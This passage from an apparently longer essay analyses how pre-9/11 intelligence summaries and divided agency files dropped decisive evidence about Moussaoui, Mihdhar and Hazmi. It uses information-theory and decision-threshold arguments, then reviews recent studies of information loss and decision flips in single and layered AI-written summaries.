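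At the time, only six people received the President's Daily Brief. A wider group, including the attorney general, the FBI director and the White House counterterrorism coordinator, received the Senior Executive Intelligence Brief instead. Its August 7 edition, *Terrorism* (2001), became public in 2012 with some passages blacked out. Officials who had read both documents in full had already described the main differences to the Associated Press (2004).

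| Subject | President's item, August 6 | Wider brief, August 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Bin Laden is determined to strike in the US | Same |
| Al-Qaeda's support structure in the US | One "that could aid attacks" | One that exists "here" |
| Hijacking | An uncorroborated 1998 report, and recent activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings" | Omitted |
| New York | Recent surveillance of federal buildings | Omitted |
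| Telephone threat | A call in May to an American embassy about an attack with explosives | Omitted |
| FBI work | About 70 full field investigations | Omitted |

The cuts removed nearly everything that had happened in 2001. The most recent plot left in the released text is the 1999 millennium plot. Some people who saw the brief worried that it made the threat look stale, understandably, since several paragraphs of history followed the alarming title.

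Officials told the Associated Press that the wider brief normally excluded raw intelligence and details of active investigations, partly to prevent leaks and partly because not every policymaker needed them. The CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, gave the 9/11 Commission two further reasons: the CIA had received the FBI's information only orally, and nobody had set clear rules for what the wider brief should contain. The cuts did not keep the embassy call from the people investigating it, because counterterrorism staff got the more important raw reports directly and had known about the call since May.

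The omitted details were also weaker than they looked. The Commission checked each one:

- The only source who mentioned hijackings in that period had walked into an FBI office, and the FBI judged that he had made up his story.
- The "surveillance" in New York was a man photographing buildings before an appointment about his citizenship. He said the pictures were for a coworker, who disappeared when he heard that the FBI was asking about him. The FBI never connected either man to terrorism.
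- The embassy call was anonymous, and neither the CIA nor the FBI could corroborate it.

The wider brief therefore left out some poor evidence, but only by luck. Nobody had cut it for being poor, and a secrecy rule would have removed a good report too.

The figure of 70 investigations is the clearest case of uncertainty absorption. A CIA analyst wrote up the FBI's material and sent a draft to an FBI analyst for review. Someone then added the figure to the final version, which the FBI analyst did not see. The count was generous because it included fundraising cases and treated each person connected with an investigation as a separate investigation. One person was dead, four had been in custody for a long time, and eight cases had been closed well before August 6. These could account for 13 of the 70.

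The brief included none of this, so the figure looked like a measure of current effort. Bush told the Commission that he had found the figure heartening. An inflated count like this does more harm than a missing one because it gives the reader a reason to think others have the problem under control.

Bush also regarded the article as historical, even though he had the fuller version. Two of the CIA analysts who worked on it had seen it as a chance to convey their view that the threat was current and serious, but they never quite wrote that. They came closest in the remark about suspicious activity, which appeared after a warning that some of the more sensational reports lacked corroboration. No National Security Council meeting followed.

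### "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly"

George Tenet's case is a good test of whether it was enough for a warning to reach the top. As director of central intelligence, he saw the threat reports every day and later said that "the system was blinking red." On August 23 his staff told him about Moussaoui in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly." They said that Moussaoui wanted to fly a 747, had paid in cash, was interested to learn that the doors do not open in flight, and wanted to simulate a trip from London to New York.

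Tenet told the 9/11 Commission that he saw no connection to al-Qaeda in the Moussaoui case. He considered it the FBI's case and did not discuss it with anyone at the FBI or the White House. The Los Angeles Times' *9/11 Panel Finds CIA Slow to See Looming Threat From Al Qaeda* reports that he acknowledged this at a public hearing.

The summary is hard to blame, because its title was very pointed and it still included the odd details. Tenet also had more of the wider context than almost anyone else in the government. If he did not connect Moussaoui with the expected attack, there is little reason to assume another senior official would have done so from the same few facts.

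The common reading fits the FBI better. The Commission found no evidence that the FBI's acting director, Thomas Pickard, or its counterterrorism chief, Dale Watson, heard about Moussaoui before the attacks. Michael Rolince, who ran the section handling the case, remembered two hallway remarks about it, but only as a warning that the Minneapolis office might call to complain. Unlike Tenet, these officials could have pressed for a warrant or a wider search. But they too would have needed a reason to treat Moussaoui as part of al-Qaeda.

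That reason existed, but senior officials did not have it. Ahmed Ressam, whom customs inspectors had caught with explosives in December 1999, was by then cooperating with investigators. After the attacks he recognized Moussaoui as someone who had been in the Afghan training camps. There is no evidence that anyone had asked him before, though one of the agents on the case could have obtained the identification by showing him a photograph. The Commission believed it would have been enough to move the warrant forward.

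### Why a summary can't restore lost evidence

Information theory sets a limit on what any chain of rewriting can deliver. Let *X* be the fact that matters, such as whether there is a plot, *Y* the field office's report and *Z* the summary that headquarters writes from it. Mutual information, written *I*(*X*;*Y*), measures how much reading *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X* on average. The data-processing inequality states that

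*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*).

A summary can't contain more information about the plot than the report it came from. Each time the summary is rewritten, the amount of information can only stay the same or fall. This limit applies however skilled the writer is, and whether the writer is a person or an AI model, although models distort text in their own ways.

The inequality holds when each layer sees only the layer below. Formally, once *Y* is known, also knowing *X* does not help predict *Z*. Real headquarters often don't meet this condition. Martin consulted the FAA, and Tenet had the threat reports. An upper tier with its own sources can know more about a plot than the people who sent the report. But if the only new material is the summary, even a reader with excellent context can learn no more from it, on average, than from the original.

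A made-up example based on the teletype shows how a small loss of detail can matter. Suppose the risk of a plot is 1% before anyone reads the field office's note, which can take one of three forms. The last row shows what happens if headquarters removes the agent's assessment, so that readers can't tell the first two notes apart.

| Note | Chance of this note if there is a plot | Chance if there is none | Risk after reading it |
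|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious facts, and the agent expects a hijacking | 60% | 5% | 10.8% |
| Suspicious facts, no assessment | 30% | 45% | 0.7% |
| No concern | 10% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Suspicious facts, assessment removed | 90% | 50% | 1.8% |

The first note has a likelihood ratio of 60 / 5 = 12, and the rewrite has a ratio of 90 / 50 = 1.8. Every statement left in the rewrite is accurate, but a reader who would have put the risk at nearly 11% after reading the first note puts it below 2% after reading the rewrite.

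Compression does not always lose this much information. A very short summary can lose nothing about *X* if it preserves the likelihood ratio, which for this one question could be a single number. The inequality also does not account for reading time. A director with ten minutes will learn more from a good one-page summary than from an unopened 26-page file. The limit is therefore a reason to choose carefully what to keep, based on what the reader might do with the information.

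### Whether a line changes the decision

As with the alert for Oahu in 1941, the decision depends on the cost of the precaution as a share of the loss it would prevent. A reader should act when the risk *p* is greater than *C* / *L*, where *C* is that cost and *L* is that loss. If a precaution costs 2 and would prevent a loss of 100, the threshold is 2%.

Suppose that everything else in a file puts the risk at 1%, and one line raises it to 5%. Without the line the reader waits, and with it the reader acts. At a risk of 5%, the expected loss is 5 from waiting and 2 from taking the precaution, so a summarizer who drops the line increases the reader's expected loss by 3. The line has decision relevance, so it must stay in the summary whatever its length. If it is 20 words in a file of 10,000, a summarizer who divides a 1,000-word summary in proportion to length will give it two words.

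An alarming line can still fail the test if it doesn't change what the reader does. A line that raises the reader's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.5% multiplies it by 15, but the reader still waits. A line that raises it from 5% to 20% sounds worse but also changes nothing, because the reader would already have acted at 5%. In the example of the three notes, removing the agent's assessment lowers the estimate from 10.8% to 1.8%, so the reader waits instead of acting. If headquarters had instead merged the second and third notes, it would have lost information without changing the reader's decision.

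A summarizer can also go wrong by applying the test to one line at a time. Suppose two independent lines each have a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Either one alone raises the risk from 1% to about 1.6%, which is below the threshold, so a summarizer who checks them separately will drop both. Together they raise it to 2.5%, and the reader should act. The Inspector General found a similar fault in the handling of Moussaoui. Don discounted a recorded remark about going on jihad because the word has many meanings, and he discounted al-Attas's will because Muslims commonly write one. Each point was fair, but nobody at headquarters properly weighed all the evidence together.

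A more basic difficulty is that the threshold depends on the reader. The table shows three readers who receive the same line, which raises their estimate of the risk from 1% to 5%. Each has a different precaution available, and each precaution would avert a loss of 100.

| Cost of the precaution | Reader acts above | At 1% | At 5% | Does the line matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | Acts | Acts | No |
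| 2 | 2% | Waits | Acts | Yes |
| 10 | 10% | Waits | Waits | No |

A summarizer who knows all the evidence but not how burdensome the reader's options are can work out the 5% but can't tell whether to keep the line. If the summarizer assumes that the reader has only burdensome options, the line will look useless. If the summarizer assumes that every line might matter to somebody, the summary will be as long as the file.

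Martin's briefings illustrate the problem. He chose facts that bore on whether Moussaoui belonged to a foreign power, because a warrant depended on that. The FAA had to make a different decision. It could send airlines an inexpensive circular urging caution or order new security measures, which would cost more. Moussaoui's exact relationship with Khattab mattered much less to either choice than his skill at flying a 747.

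A summarizer could ask each reader for a list of possible actions and roughly what each would require. In the summer of 2001, most domestic agencies could not have supplied such a list. The 9/11 Commission found that they had no plan for responding to a terrorist threat inside the country, and that nobody had told them to make one.

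## Evidence divided among agencies: the search for Mihdhar and Hazmi

Several offices each held only part of the evidence about Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the hijackers. This evidence mostly kept its original wording, unlike the evidence about Moussaoui, which lost some of its meaning as officials rewrote it. By March 2000, the CIA had a report that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI, whose job would have been to find him there, didn't learn this until August 22, 2001, twenty days before the two men helped crash an airliner into the Pentagon.

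The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General counted at least five occasions on which the FBI could have found out about Mihdhar and Hazmi sooner. The 9/11 Commission listed ten opportunities missed before the attacks, and the first seven concern these two men.

### Kuala Lumpur, January 2000

In late 1999 the NSA analyzed communications linked to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East and learned that several members of an "operational cadre" would travel to Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, in early January. The analysts had three first names: Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. They guessed correctly that Salem was Nawaf's younger brother, according to *Staff Statement 2*, by the 9/11 Commission's staff.

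The NSA could have learned more from its own database, which suggested that Nawaf's surname was al-Hazmi and that he was an old friend of Khalid. State Department records also showed that Hazmi had received his visa in the same city as Mihdhar, at almost the same time. But the Commission found that the NSA saw its job as answering requests from agencies such as the CIA and "waited to be asked."

Its report on the planned trip reached the FBI director in his daily threat update on January 4, a day before Mihdhar landed in Malaysia. Mihdhar's passport contained a multiple-entry US visa, and his visa application gave New York as his destination. This information would have made the trip the FBI's business, but the director did not have it because the CIA was only then discovering it.

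"Dwight," an FBI agent on loan to the CIA's Bin Laden Unit, read about the visa within hours. At about 9:30 a.m. he began writing a formal report to the FBI, which only the unit's supervisors could release. At about 4 p.m. "Michelle," the CIA desk officer following Mihdhar, added a note asking him to hold off for now, on the instructions of "John," the unit's deputy chief. About three hours later she told CIA stations by cable that copies of the travel documents had gone "to the FBI for further investigation."

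The Inspector General found nothing to support that statement. About a week later Dwight asked John whether the report was "a no go" or he should rewrite it, and the CIA could not find a reply. Everyone involved later said they remembered nothing about the report, so what happened to it remains unexplained. A general refusal to share is unlikely to be the reason, since the unit sent more than 1,000 such reports between July 1999 and the attacks, most of them to the FBI. Michelle's cable may have done lasting harm, because anyone who read it would have thought the FBI already knew about the visa.

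A CIA officer working at FBI headquarters also briefed two supervisors there on Mihdhar's travels. He wrote down exactly what he had told them, in case the FBI complained later. He had read about the visa in three cables, but his record doesn't include it.

### The flight to Los Angeles

On January 8 the two men flew to Bangkok, where officials received the CIA's alert too late to follow them. On January 14 the head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit told his superiors that officials were still tracking the group, but the Commission found no evidence that anyone was. Mihdhar and Hazmi flew to Los Angeles on January 15.

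In early March the CIA's Bangkok station reported Hazmi's full name and his flight. Another CIA office replied that it had read the cable "with interest," and several people in the Bin Laden Unit opened it, but nobody acted. The desk officer who had handled the trip was no longer responsible for it. John later compared the CIA's approach to a zone defense, in which each player guards an area, and the FBI's to man-to-man defense, in which each player follows an opponent. Hazmi had left the area the CIA was covering, and the FBI did not know to follow him.

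In San Diego the pair rented an apartment, opened bank accounts and took flying lessons under their own names. In May 2000 they moved into the house of an FBI informant. He mentioned his lodgers to his FBI contact, who did not ask for their full names. FBI headquarters had made al-Qaeda a top counterterrorism priority the year before, but the San Diego office put drug trafficking first and counterterrorism fourth. Even with the full names, the office would have found no warning about either man, because the CIA had not put them on a watchlist.

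### The man in the photograph

After al-Qaeda bombed the USS Cole in October 2000, investigators came to suspect a man called Khallad of directing the attack. On January 4, 2001, a CIA officer showed photographs from Kuala Lumpur to an informant shared by the CIA and the FBI. The informant was 90% sure that one showed Khallad, which meant Mihdhar had probably met the man suspected of directing the Cole bombing.

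An FBI agent was present for most of the interview, but he spoke none of the informant's languages and the CIA officer usually did not translate. The agent relied on the reports the CIA distributed to other agencies, unaware that they contained only part of what the informant said. The identification appeared only in the CIA's internal cables, and the CIA officer may not have realized it mattered.

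It did not prompt the CIA to look for Mihdhar again. He had left the United States in June 2000 and needed a new visa to return, so a watchlist entry at this point might have stopped him.

### June 11, 2001

In May 2001 John, by then on loan to the FBI, reread the old cables because the summer's threat reports worried him, including those about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight. He was thinking about an attack in Southeast Asia and did not check whether either man was in the United States. At his request, the CIA had "Mary," an FBI analyst in the Bin Laden Unit, review the whole episode in her spare time.

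Meanwhile "Donna," an FBI headquarters analyst, arranged a meeting in New York with agents investigating the Cole bombing. Mary and a CIA analyst, "Peter," came with her. The meeting had no agenda. The agents expected the visitors to bring information, while the visitors thought they had come to brainstorm. Donna showed three of the photographs and asked whether anyone recognized a particular Cole suspect. The agents wanted to know who had taken the pictures and why, but she could not tell them.

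| Fact | Who held it | Why the agents did not learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Mihdhar's link to the suspected terrorist facility | Donna | The NSA restricted its reports, and she had not asked for clearance |
| Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight and the identification of Khallad | Peter | Nobody asked him, and he thought he had no authority to share CIA information |
| The facility's link to the 1998 embassy bombings in East Africa | The New York agents | They knew it from their own investigation |

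The second row follows the 9/11 Commission's account. The Inspector General could not establish how much Peter knew that day.

The agents would have recognized the facility at once, and its link to Mihdhar would have made them very interested in him. The NSA had sent the same reports to the FBI's New York office about a year and a half earlier. The agents also wanted to use the photographs in Yemen, where the authorities had had them since January, but Donna believed she needed the CIA's permission before leaving the photographs with them.

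All these people worked at roughly the same level, and for a few hours they were in the same building. Two days later Mihdhar received a new visa, and he landed in New York on July 4.

### The wall

The restriction on Donna's reports came from what officials called "the wall," the separation of intelligence investigations from criminal ones. The wall grew out of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law under which FBI agents in Minneapolis had sought a warrant for Moussaoui. Courts allowed prosecutors to use evidence from searches and wiretaps under the act only if collecting foreign intelligence had been the primary purpose. The Justice Department feared that judges would exclude evidence if prosecutors seemed to be directing the surveillance, so in 1995 it issued written limits on their contact with intelligence investigators.

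The limits grew after the special court that approves such surveillance learned in 2000 of errors in about 100 applications, many of them concerning the wall in al-Qaeda cases. The court began requiring recipients of the material to certify that they understood the restrictions, and it required the NSA to mark any report based on such surveillance. Checking every report would have delayed delivery, so the NSA put a warning on all its counterterrorism reports telling the FBI to ask before giving them to criminal investigators. The FBI got the reports faster, but the warning made them harder to use.

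Donna was therefore following a real rule, but it only required her to ask the NSA for permission. She asked on August 27, eleven weeks after the meeting, and the NSA agreed within about a day.

### A "routine" search

Mary started her review on July 24 and found the cable about Hazmi's flight on August 21. She told the Inspector General that at this point "it all clicks for me." The next day she and Donna learned from immigration records that Mihdhar was probably still in the country. They had both men put on a watchlist by August 24.

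Donna called an intelligence agent in New York to say the search was urgent. But she marked the written request "routine," which gave the office 30 days, and later explained that the case was "no bigger" than any other intelligence investigation. "Scott," one of the Cole agents, saw the request and wanted to join the search. Donna told him to delete his copy because he was a criminal investigator, and he warned in an email that "someday someone will die."

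Donna consulted an FBI lawyer who, by her account, agreed with her. The Commission later concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules. Scott could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing Cole investigation, and the NSA had cleared its information for him. The Inspector General found another basis for a search that nobody had noticed. Mihdhar had committed a crime by falsely stating on his latest visa application that he had never been to the United States, and no intelligence restriction applied to the application.

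The search went to "Richard," who had never run an intelligence investigation. He started on September 4, after finishing more urgent work. He checked police and motor vehicle records and asked Marriott hotels in New York about Mihdhar. He found nothing on either man in a commercial database, although the FBI found Hazmi in it after the attacks. His request to the Los Angeles office went out on September 11.

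The Commission thought a larger search might, with luck, have found the men and that detaining them could have derailed the plot. It was more doubtful that the watchlist could have stopped the plot. Al-Qaeda had coped when other operatives failed to enter the country, and neither man was a pilot.

### Mukhtar

The CIA also failed to combine evidence held entirely in its own files. In April 2001 it began analyzing reports about someone called Mukhtar, an associate of Bin Laden's lieutenant Abu Zubaydah, who seemed to be planning attacks. In June another report described a "Khaled" recruiting people to travel abroad, including to the United States, where colleagues would meet them. In July the source of that report identified Khaled from a photograph as Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the main planner of the September 11 attacks. On August 28 the Bin Laden Unit received a cable reporting that Mohammed's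 nickname was Mukhtar, but nobody connected this with the reports from the spring.

The CIA had thought of Mohammed as a freelance terrorist. After his 1996 indictment for a plot against airliners, it assigned him to a branch that tracked down fugitives. That branch did no analysis, and no other unit was responsible for working out what new reports about him meant. Investigators later found that Mohammed had communicated with a phone that Ramzi Binalshibh, one of the 9/11 organizers, also used to contact Moussaoui. Finding that link in time would have required substantial, quick help from Germany.

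Hill told the congressional inquiry that in late August the Phoenix memo, the Moussaoui case and the search for Mihdhar and Hazmi were all in the same section of FBI headquarters. Apparently nobody there considered them together.

### Two weak reports

Better filtering within each agency would not have solved this problem, because a filter judges one report at a time. Suppose the risk of a plot is 1 in 1,000, and two offices each receive a report that is three times as likely if there is a plot. Together, however, the two reports are 200 times as likely. The figures are made up, but they fit together:

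| Reports received | Chance if there is a plot | Chance if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Risk afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 3% | 1% | 3 | 0.3% |
| The second | 3% | 1% | 3 | 0.3% |
| Both | 2% | 0.01% | 200 | 17% |

If there is no plot, the reports are unrelated and both appear only once in 10,000 cases. If there is a plot, they usually appear together because they have the same cause. An office that forwards anything with a risk above 1% would discard either report on its own. Multiplying the two ratios, as if the reports were independent whether or not there was a plot, gives only 9 and a risk of 0.9%, still below the cutoff.

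For someone who already has the first report, the second has a likelihood ratio of 200 / 3, or about 67. A weak report may therefore be most useful to a colleague in another agency who holds its counterpart. The New York agents were in that position with Mihdhar's link to the facility.

Sending both reports upward is a less reliable way to bring them together. If two chains each delivered 41% of signals, as in the earlier four-tier example, both reports would reach the top only about one time in six, even if every tier recognized them as signals. Someone at the top would then have to notice the connection. The CIA's and FBI's chains met mainly at the White House, and the Commission found that the FBI director had almost no relationship with the president during most of the Clinton administration.

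### The cost of looking for pairs

Checking reports in combination is the obvious response, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Among *n* reports there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 reports form 499,500 pairs. Checking each pair for one minute would take 8,325 hours, or about four working years. If the checkers wrongly flagged one pair in 1,000, they would produce about 500 false alarms. Doubling the number of reports would roughly quadruple the number of pairs. Larger combinations are more numerous still, and 1,000 reports contain more than 166 million groups of three.

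Dividing the reports among agencies reduces the work of comparing them, but only because some pairs can no longer be compared. If two agencies hold 500 reports each and share nothing, each can compare 124,750 pairs. Nobody can compare the other 250,000 pairs, just over half the total, because each agency holds only one of the two reports. With five agencies holding 200 reports each, about 80% of the pairs cannot be compared.

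An index can make the search manageable. If the 1,000 reports fall into 100 groups of ten that each mention the same person, there are only 4,500 pairs within the groups, or 75 hours of work. An index of names could have connected several reports about Hazmi. But it would not have connected "Mukhtar" with Khalid Sheikh Mohammed until somebody recorded that this was his nickname, and it could not have connected the Phoenix memo with Moussaoui, whom the memo did not mention. Someone would have needed a theory about flight students to look for that connection.

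### "Connect the dots"

Describing the missed opportunities, the Commission wrote that "Analysis was not pooled" and that agencies often lost information when passing it between foreign and domestic work. It compared the agencies to hospital specialists who order tests and prescribe drugs without an attending physician to coordinate them.

People usually describe this as a failure to "connect the dots," but *How to Do It?*, chapter 13 of the 9/11 Commission's report, calls this and similar labels "too narrow" because they "describe the symptoms, not the disease." In its account, the underlying problem was that "no one was firmly in charge of managing the case." The chapter later says that without analysis of all sources together, "it is not possible to 'connect the dots.'" The two passages are compatible if agencies need to pool their intelligence and also make someone responsible for using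 it.

One objection is that "connecting the dots" is a misleading metaphor. In a children's puzzle, every dot belongs to the picture, and numbers show the order in which to join them. An analyst has no such guide, which is Wohlstetter's point about hindsight. The objection applies well to the Phoenix memo but less well to Mihdhar and Hazmi, because an analyst can connect reports about the same man without knowing what he is planning. Some people also saw at the time that the information was important. Dwight tried to send the FBI the visa details in January 2000, and the New York agents asked about the photographs as soon as they saw them.

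Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, made a broader objection in "The 9/11 Report: A Dissent" (The New York Times, August 29, 2004). He argued that hindsight makes missed opportunities easy to find and tempts people to blame systemic failures that "can be corrected by changing the apparatus" (quoted in Naughton, *Richard Posner on the 9/11 Commission Report*). The alternatives he gave were bad luck, a skillful enemy and the difficulty of protecting an almost unlimited number of targets against suicide attacks.

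Posner developed the argument in a book, *Preventing Surprise Attacks*. According to its publisher, the Hoover Institution, he argued that the Commission had exaggerated the benefits of centralizing control over intelligence. *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (Anderson, 2005) summarizes his conclusion that the country had probably already reached the limits of what it could do to prevent serious surprise attacks, and that reforms might solve some problems while making others worse.

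Posner's doubts about prevention are reasonable, and the Commission shared some of them. But luck does not explain why the CIA's report stayed a draft or why Donna waited eleven weeks to ask for clearance. A government could fix such faults without reorganizing its agencies, so much of his case against centralization still holds. A single center might also judge everything by one set of priorities, and a report that its analysts overlooked would then be less likely to be noticed elsewhere.

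### Pooling after 2004

The 9/11 Commission recommended a national intelligence director and a counterterrorism center that would analyze intelligence from every agency and plan joint operations. It also recommended replacing the "need to know" with a "need to share," because the old rule depended on officials knowing in advance who would need a piece of information. Under its proposal, agencies would first write each report for a wide readership, keeping the details of sources separate. Readers could then request more detail, and the system would record each request.

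Congress adopted many of these proposals, with changes, in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act created a director of national intelligence and gave the new National Counterterrorism Center the main responsibility for analyzing terrorism intelligence. The Commission had already noticed a drawback of the new willingness to share intelligence. After the attacks, officials circulated "practically every reported threat, however dubious," even to the president.

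The most direct test came on December 25, 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to set off a bomb hidden in his underwear on a Northwest Airlines flight from Amsterdam to Detroit. The bomb failed to explode properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him. In November his father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about his extremist contacts in Yemen, and the embassy had sent the warning to other agencies, including the new center. Separate reports had described the plans of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, and some partly identified Abdulmutallab.

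The Senate intelligence committee published a summary of its review in May 2010 that listed 14 points of failure. Analysts at both the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center had failed to connect the reports on Abdulmutallab. The committee concluded that the center was not organized well enough for its task and that, in practice, no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking and identifying all terrorist threats. The Commission had described much the same problem in 2004, and Congress had since created an organization to solve it.

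The case is an imperfect test of pooling because some of the information still had not been shared. The CIA did not distribute important reporting until after the attempt, and some FBI analysts could not see all the relevant reports. But the center had the father's warning and access to much of the other intelligence, so a lack of sharing explains only part of the failure.

The committee also found that analysts had focused more on threats to American interests in Yemen than on threats to the United States, much as John had focused on Malaysia in 2001. It criticized the agencies' search tools too. The State Department at first failed to find Abdulmutallab's American visa because someone had misspelled his name. When Richard described his database search for Mihdhar and Hazmi, he had mentioned spelling variations as a common reason for finding nothing.

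## What layered AI summaries keep and drop

Investigators had to use old cables and people's memories to reconstruct how the evidence about Mihdhar and Hazmi was lost. With AI systems, researchers can send the same evidence through a reporting chain many times, change one step and count how often the result changes. But most experiments so far test only a single summary, not summaries of other summaries.

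### Whether the decision survives

A summary can be accurate and still lead its reader to a different decision. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured how often this happens with financial documents. They used 300 sections of quarterly reports in which managers discuss their results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, all from S&P 100 companies. A model cut each document to about 4% of its length. Another model read either the original or the summary and gave probabilities for a pessimistic, neutral or optimistic view of the company. The researchers counted a decision as flipped if the most probable view differed between the original and the summary.

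Models don't always give the same answer to the same text, so Lee and colleagues also had the readers reread the originals. The table averages results from two readers, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the summaries, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash also contributed to the last two rows.

| What the reader received | Flips, quarterly reports | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
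| The original again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summaries of fixed-size pieces, joined together | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| A summary written to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| A merger of two models' summaries | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| One of two models' summaries, chosen by checking both against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

An ordinary summary changed the decision for nearly a third of the quarterly reports, more than four times as often as rereading did. In a smaller test, longer summaries of up to 40 bullet points brought the reader's probabilities closer to those for the original, but still changed the decision much more often than rereading did.

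To find out what was missing, Lee and colleagues split the documents into single facts. Some were headline results, and others were context, such as caveats, comparisons or offsetting costs. Context made up 25% of the facts in the quarterly reports but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing context to summaries that had flipped a decision, 37% of the decisions flipped back. When they added the same number of random or boilerplate facts instead, 16–19% flipped back. Missing context therefore explains some of the flips, but most remained after the researchers restored it.

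In rewriting, the summaries kept results but dropped the information a reader needed to interpret them, as the President's brief did with its figure of 70 FBI investigations.

The choice of model also affects what the reader decides. Lee and colleagues compared four summarizers and found that any two summaries of the same document led the reader to the same decision only about 75% of the time. Someone who reads one model's summary sees only what that model selected, much as the FBI's lawyers saw only what Martin selected.

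The readers were small, fast models, and no human analysts took part. The experiment also treats the decision based on the full document as the standard, though that decision may be wrong. In a commercial forecasting system, summaries that the researchers had checked against the source predicted stock returns slightly better than the full documents did, so a good summary can apparently remove noise as well as signals.

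### What a model treats as important

A summarizer has to judge importance from the document in front of it, which is the same problem as sorting by local relevance. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jan Trienes and colleagues, which found that models' judgments of what is important match people's only weakly. They also cite a 2025 study by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, which found that model summaries of scientific studies often overgeneralize the conclusion by omitting details that limit its scope. For example, a summary might turn "the drug helped adults under 60 over twelve weeks" into "the drug helps patients," and a doctor treating an 80-year-old would not learn that the finding covered only adults under 60.

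Ordinary consistency checks can miss an omitted caveat, because leaving one out doesn't contradict the source. Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, had models write an abstract and a one-line summary of the same scientific paper. The one-line summary contradicted the abstract in at most 0.4% of cases. That is reassuring about outright errors, but it doesn't measure how often the summaries left out caveats.

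Choosing what to keep is also hard before anyone has asked a question. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) describes a test in which an AI system answered 1,540 questions from stored summaries, without access to the original material. It got 378 wrong, or 24.5%. In 41.3% of those errors, the summary did not contain the needed information. In another 28.8%, the summary had replaced a specific detail with something vaguer, such as "her home country" instead of "Sweden". Together, these two faults account for wrong answers to about 17% of all questions.

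The model wrote its summary without access to the later question about Sweden. The FBI analysts who received the Phoenix memo were in a similar position, because they had no requirement to guide them. But most questions in such a test concern ordinary facts, so the results give little evidence about whether a summary would keep a rare fact that seems odd or unimportant on first reading.

*Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (Gong, Sur and colleagues, 2026) uses an idea from information theory to test whether longer summaries solve the problem. The "rate" is the length of the summary, and the "distortion" is the share of questions that a reader can't answer from it. Models wrote summaries of increasing length for passages of around 5,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1-mini then used the summaries to answer questions about the passages, from the main points to fine details.

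In summaries under about 300 words, small models such as GPT-5-nano did about as well as larger ones. Above 500 words, the smaller models made poor use of the extra space, and for some models longer summaries led to worse answers. Gong and colleagues suggest that inconsistencies or invented details in the longer texts may have confused the reader.

Gong and colleagues' method can also give a high score to a summary that omits the decisive fact, because it gives equal weight to questions at the same level of detail. Suppose a document contains five facts that take 6, 8, 10, 12 and 30 words to state. A summary needs 36 words to cover the four shortest but 66 to cover all five. If every fact counts equally, the best 36-word summary leaves out the longest fact, even if it is the only one that would change the reader's decision.

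### What another layer changes

All these losses occur in a single summary, so they can't show whether adding layers makes them worse. Lee and colleagues came close to testing this when they cut documents into fixed-size pieces, summarized each piece separately, and joined the results, but no model had to summarize a summary. With one reader, this method produced more flips on the quarterly reports than an ordinary summary did (37.0% against 33.0%), and with the other it produced fewer (23.1% against 29.9%).

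*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) provides the clearest comparison, using five models and 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. In the simplest method, a model summarized the whole debate in one step. In the two-layer method, it first summarized each speech under headings such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, then combined those summaries. The three-layer method added a step in between, with one summary of all the speakers' positions, another of all their arguments, and so on.

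To see whose contributions the final summary had kept, Cunningham and colleagues had another model reconstruct each speech from it. They then scored how similar each reconstruction was to the original speech. Three people checked a sample of the reconstructions against the summaries and rated 96% of them accurate.

The researchers fitted a curve relating these scores to when a person spoke. The table shows the scores that their published coefficients imply for the first speaker, someone halfway through the debate and the last speaker. A perfect match would score 1.

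| Model | One layer: first, middle, last | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.44, 0.20, 0.21 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.47, 0.49, 0.45 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.34, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.17, 0.08, 0.55 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.28 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

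In all five models, people who spoke in the middle of the debate were represented better with three layers of summaries than with a single summary. If each layer only added another chance to drop material, they should have been represented worse. This is probably because a model reading a long debate in one go tends to neglect the middle. Summarizing each speech separately guarantees it some attention before it is combined with the others. Telling the model to give every speaker equal attention had no significant effect on this bias.

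The gain came with drawbacks. With Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5, the summaries represented the first speaker less well as the number of layers increased. Phi-4 and Gemma 3, two small models, favored the last speaker much more strongly with two layers than with one. The summaries were also less faithful to speeches by people who spoke languages other than English. Adding layers did little to fix this, since a bias that the model applies at every layer won't average out.

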